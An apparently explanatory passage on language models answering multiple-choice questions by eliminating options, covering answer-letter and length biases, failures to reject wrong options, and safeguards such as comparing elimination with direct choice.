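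A model's preference for certain answer letters can also lead it to eliminate the correct option. Without the correction for this preference, elimination lowered Qwen2.5-14B's arithmetic accuracy from 74.2 to 65.1 percent when the correct answers were spread over all the letters, but raised it from 92.9 to 98.9 percent when every correct answer was A. A test with an uneven answer key can therefore make a biased elimination method look effective.

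Length has a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) rewrote the options so that the correct one was shorter or longer than the others. On one set of bird photographs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65 percent when all the options were long, 55 percent when only the correct one was short and 80 percent when only the correct one was long. Accuracy fell and the preference for long answers grew stronger when models had to reject three options and keep the remaining one.

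A model may also choose the best available option without rejecting the others as false. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) selected questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then asked the model about each option separately. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 95 percent of the correct options but rejected only 73 percent of the wrong ones. LLaMA 3 70B rejected only 42 percent of the wrong ones.

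In yes-or-no form, these models therefore seldom rejected the correct answer but often failed to reject wrong ones. GPT-4o's miss rate, β, was about 5 percent on questions it could already answer reliably, so it is probably higher on harder ones.

Models also often pick a wrong option when the correct one is missing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless text and told GPT-4o that it could reply "no answer". It still picked one of the wrong options about 40 percent of the time. In Atabuzzaman and colleagues' tests, models chose "none of the above" in only 3 to 33.5 percent of the questions where it was correct. A model that has already eliminated the correct option will therefore often pick one of the rest without indicating that anything is wrong.

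### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to compare elimination with direct choice. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger's figures for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA imply that disagreement between the two would have revealed about 76 percent of its wrong eliminations. When they disagreed, direct choice was right about 80 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent of wrong eliminations, GPT-3.5 also chose the wrong answer directly, so finding those errors requires another source of information.

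Another safeguard, used by some of the training methods described earlier, is to lower a rejected option's weight instead of deleting it. With GPT-4o's rates above, a rejection should divide an option's odds by about 15 (0.73/0.05). A second rejection by the same model after a change of wording should lower the odds by much less, because it may repeat the same mistake.

Programs that use several answers from a model should also avoid skipping questions just to save money. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, analysed programs that infer some answers from earlier ones and never revisit them. On a four-option question, such a program would ask about one option at a time and, after three rejections, accept the fourth without asking. If the model's only mistake is to reject the correct option, the program gives a wrong answer unless that option comes last, so in a random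 order it is wrong three times out of four.

Asking about all four options leaves no candidates, which reveals the mistake but does not by itself recover the answer. The program can then restore all the options and ask for a direct choice, or send the question to a person.

### When these models label data for other systems

A language model that supplies eliminations for testing other systems can make its own mistakes look like correct answers. Suppose the model answers 90 percent of four-option questions correctly, and a program turns each answer into an elimination by striking out one of the other three options at random. As in negative learning, 10 percent of the answers are wrong but only 3.3 percent of the eliminations are.

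A perfect system would choose those wrongly eliminated answers and score 90 percent. A copy of the annotating model would score 100 percent, because the program never eliminates the model's own answer. With any number of options, a perfect system's score equals the annotating model's accuracy, and the copy still scores 100 percent.

Asking the model to strike out the least plausible option reduces wrong eliminations but inflates every system's score. Systems rarely choose an obviously wrong option, so their mistakes match the eliminations less often than the estimator assumes. The collector can correct for this with a transition matrix measured on gold items, but only if those items resemble the rest of the test.

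When collecting training data, a researcher can also ask the model to answer each question directly, then set aside the items where it rules out the answer it chose. This removes some mistakes caused by negation or wording, but not those where the model consistently favors the same wrong answer. A classifier trained on the remaining labels may learn to repeat those mistakes.
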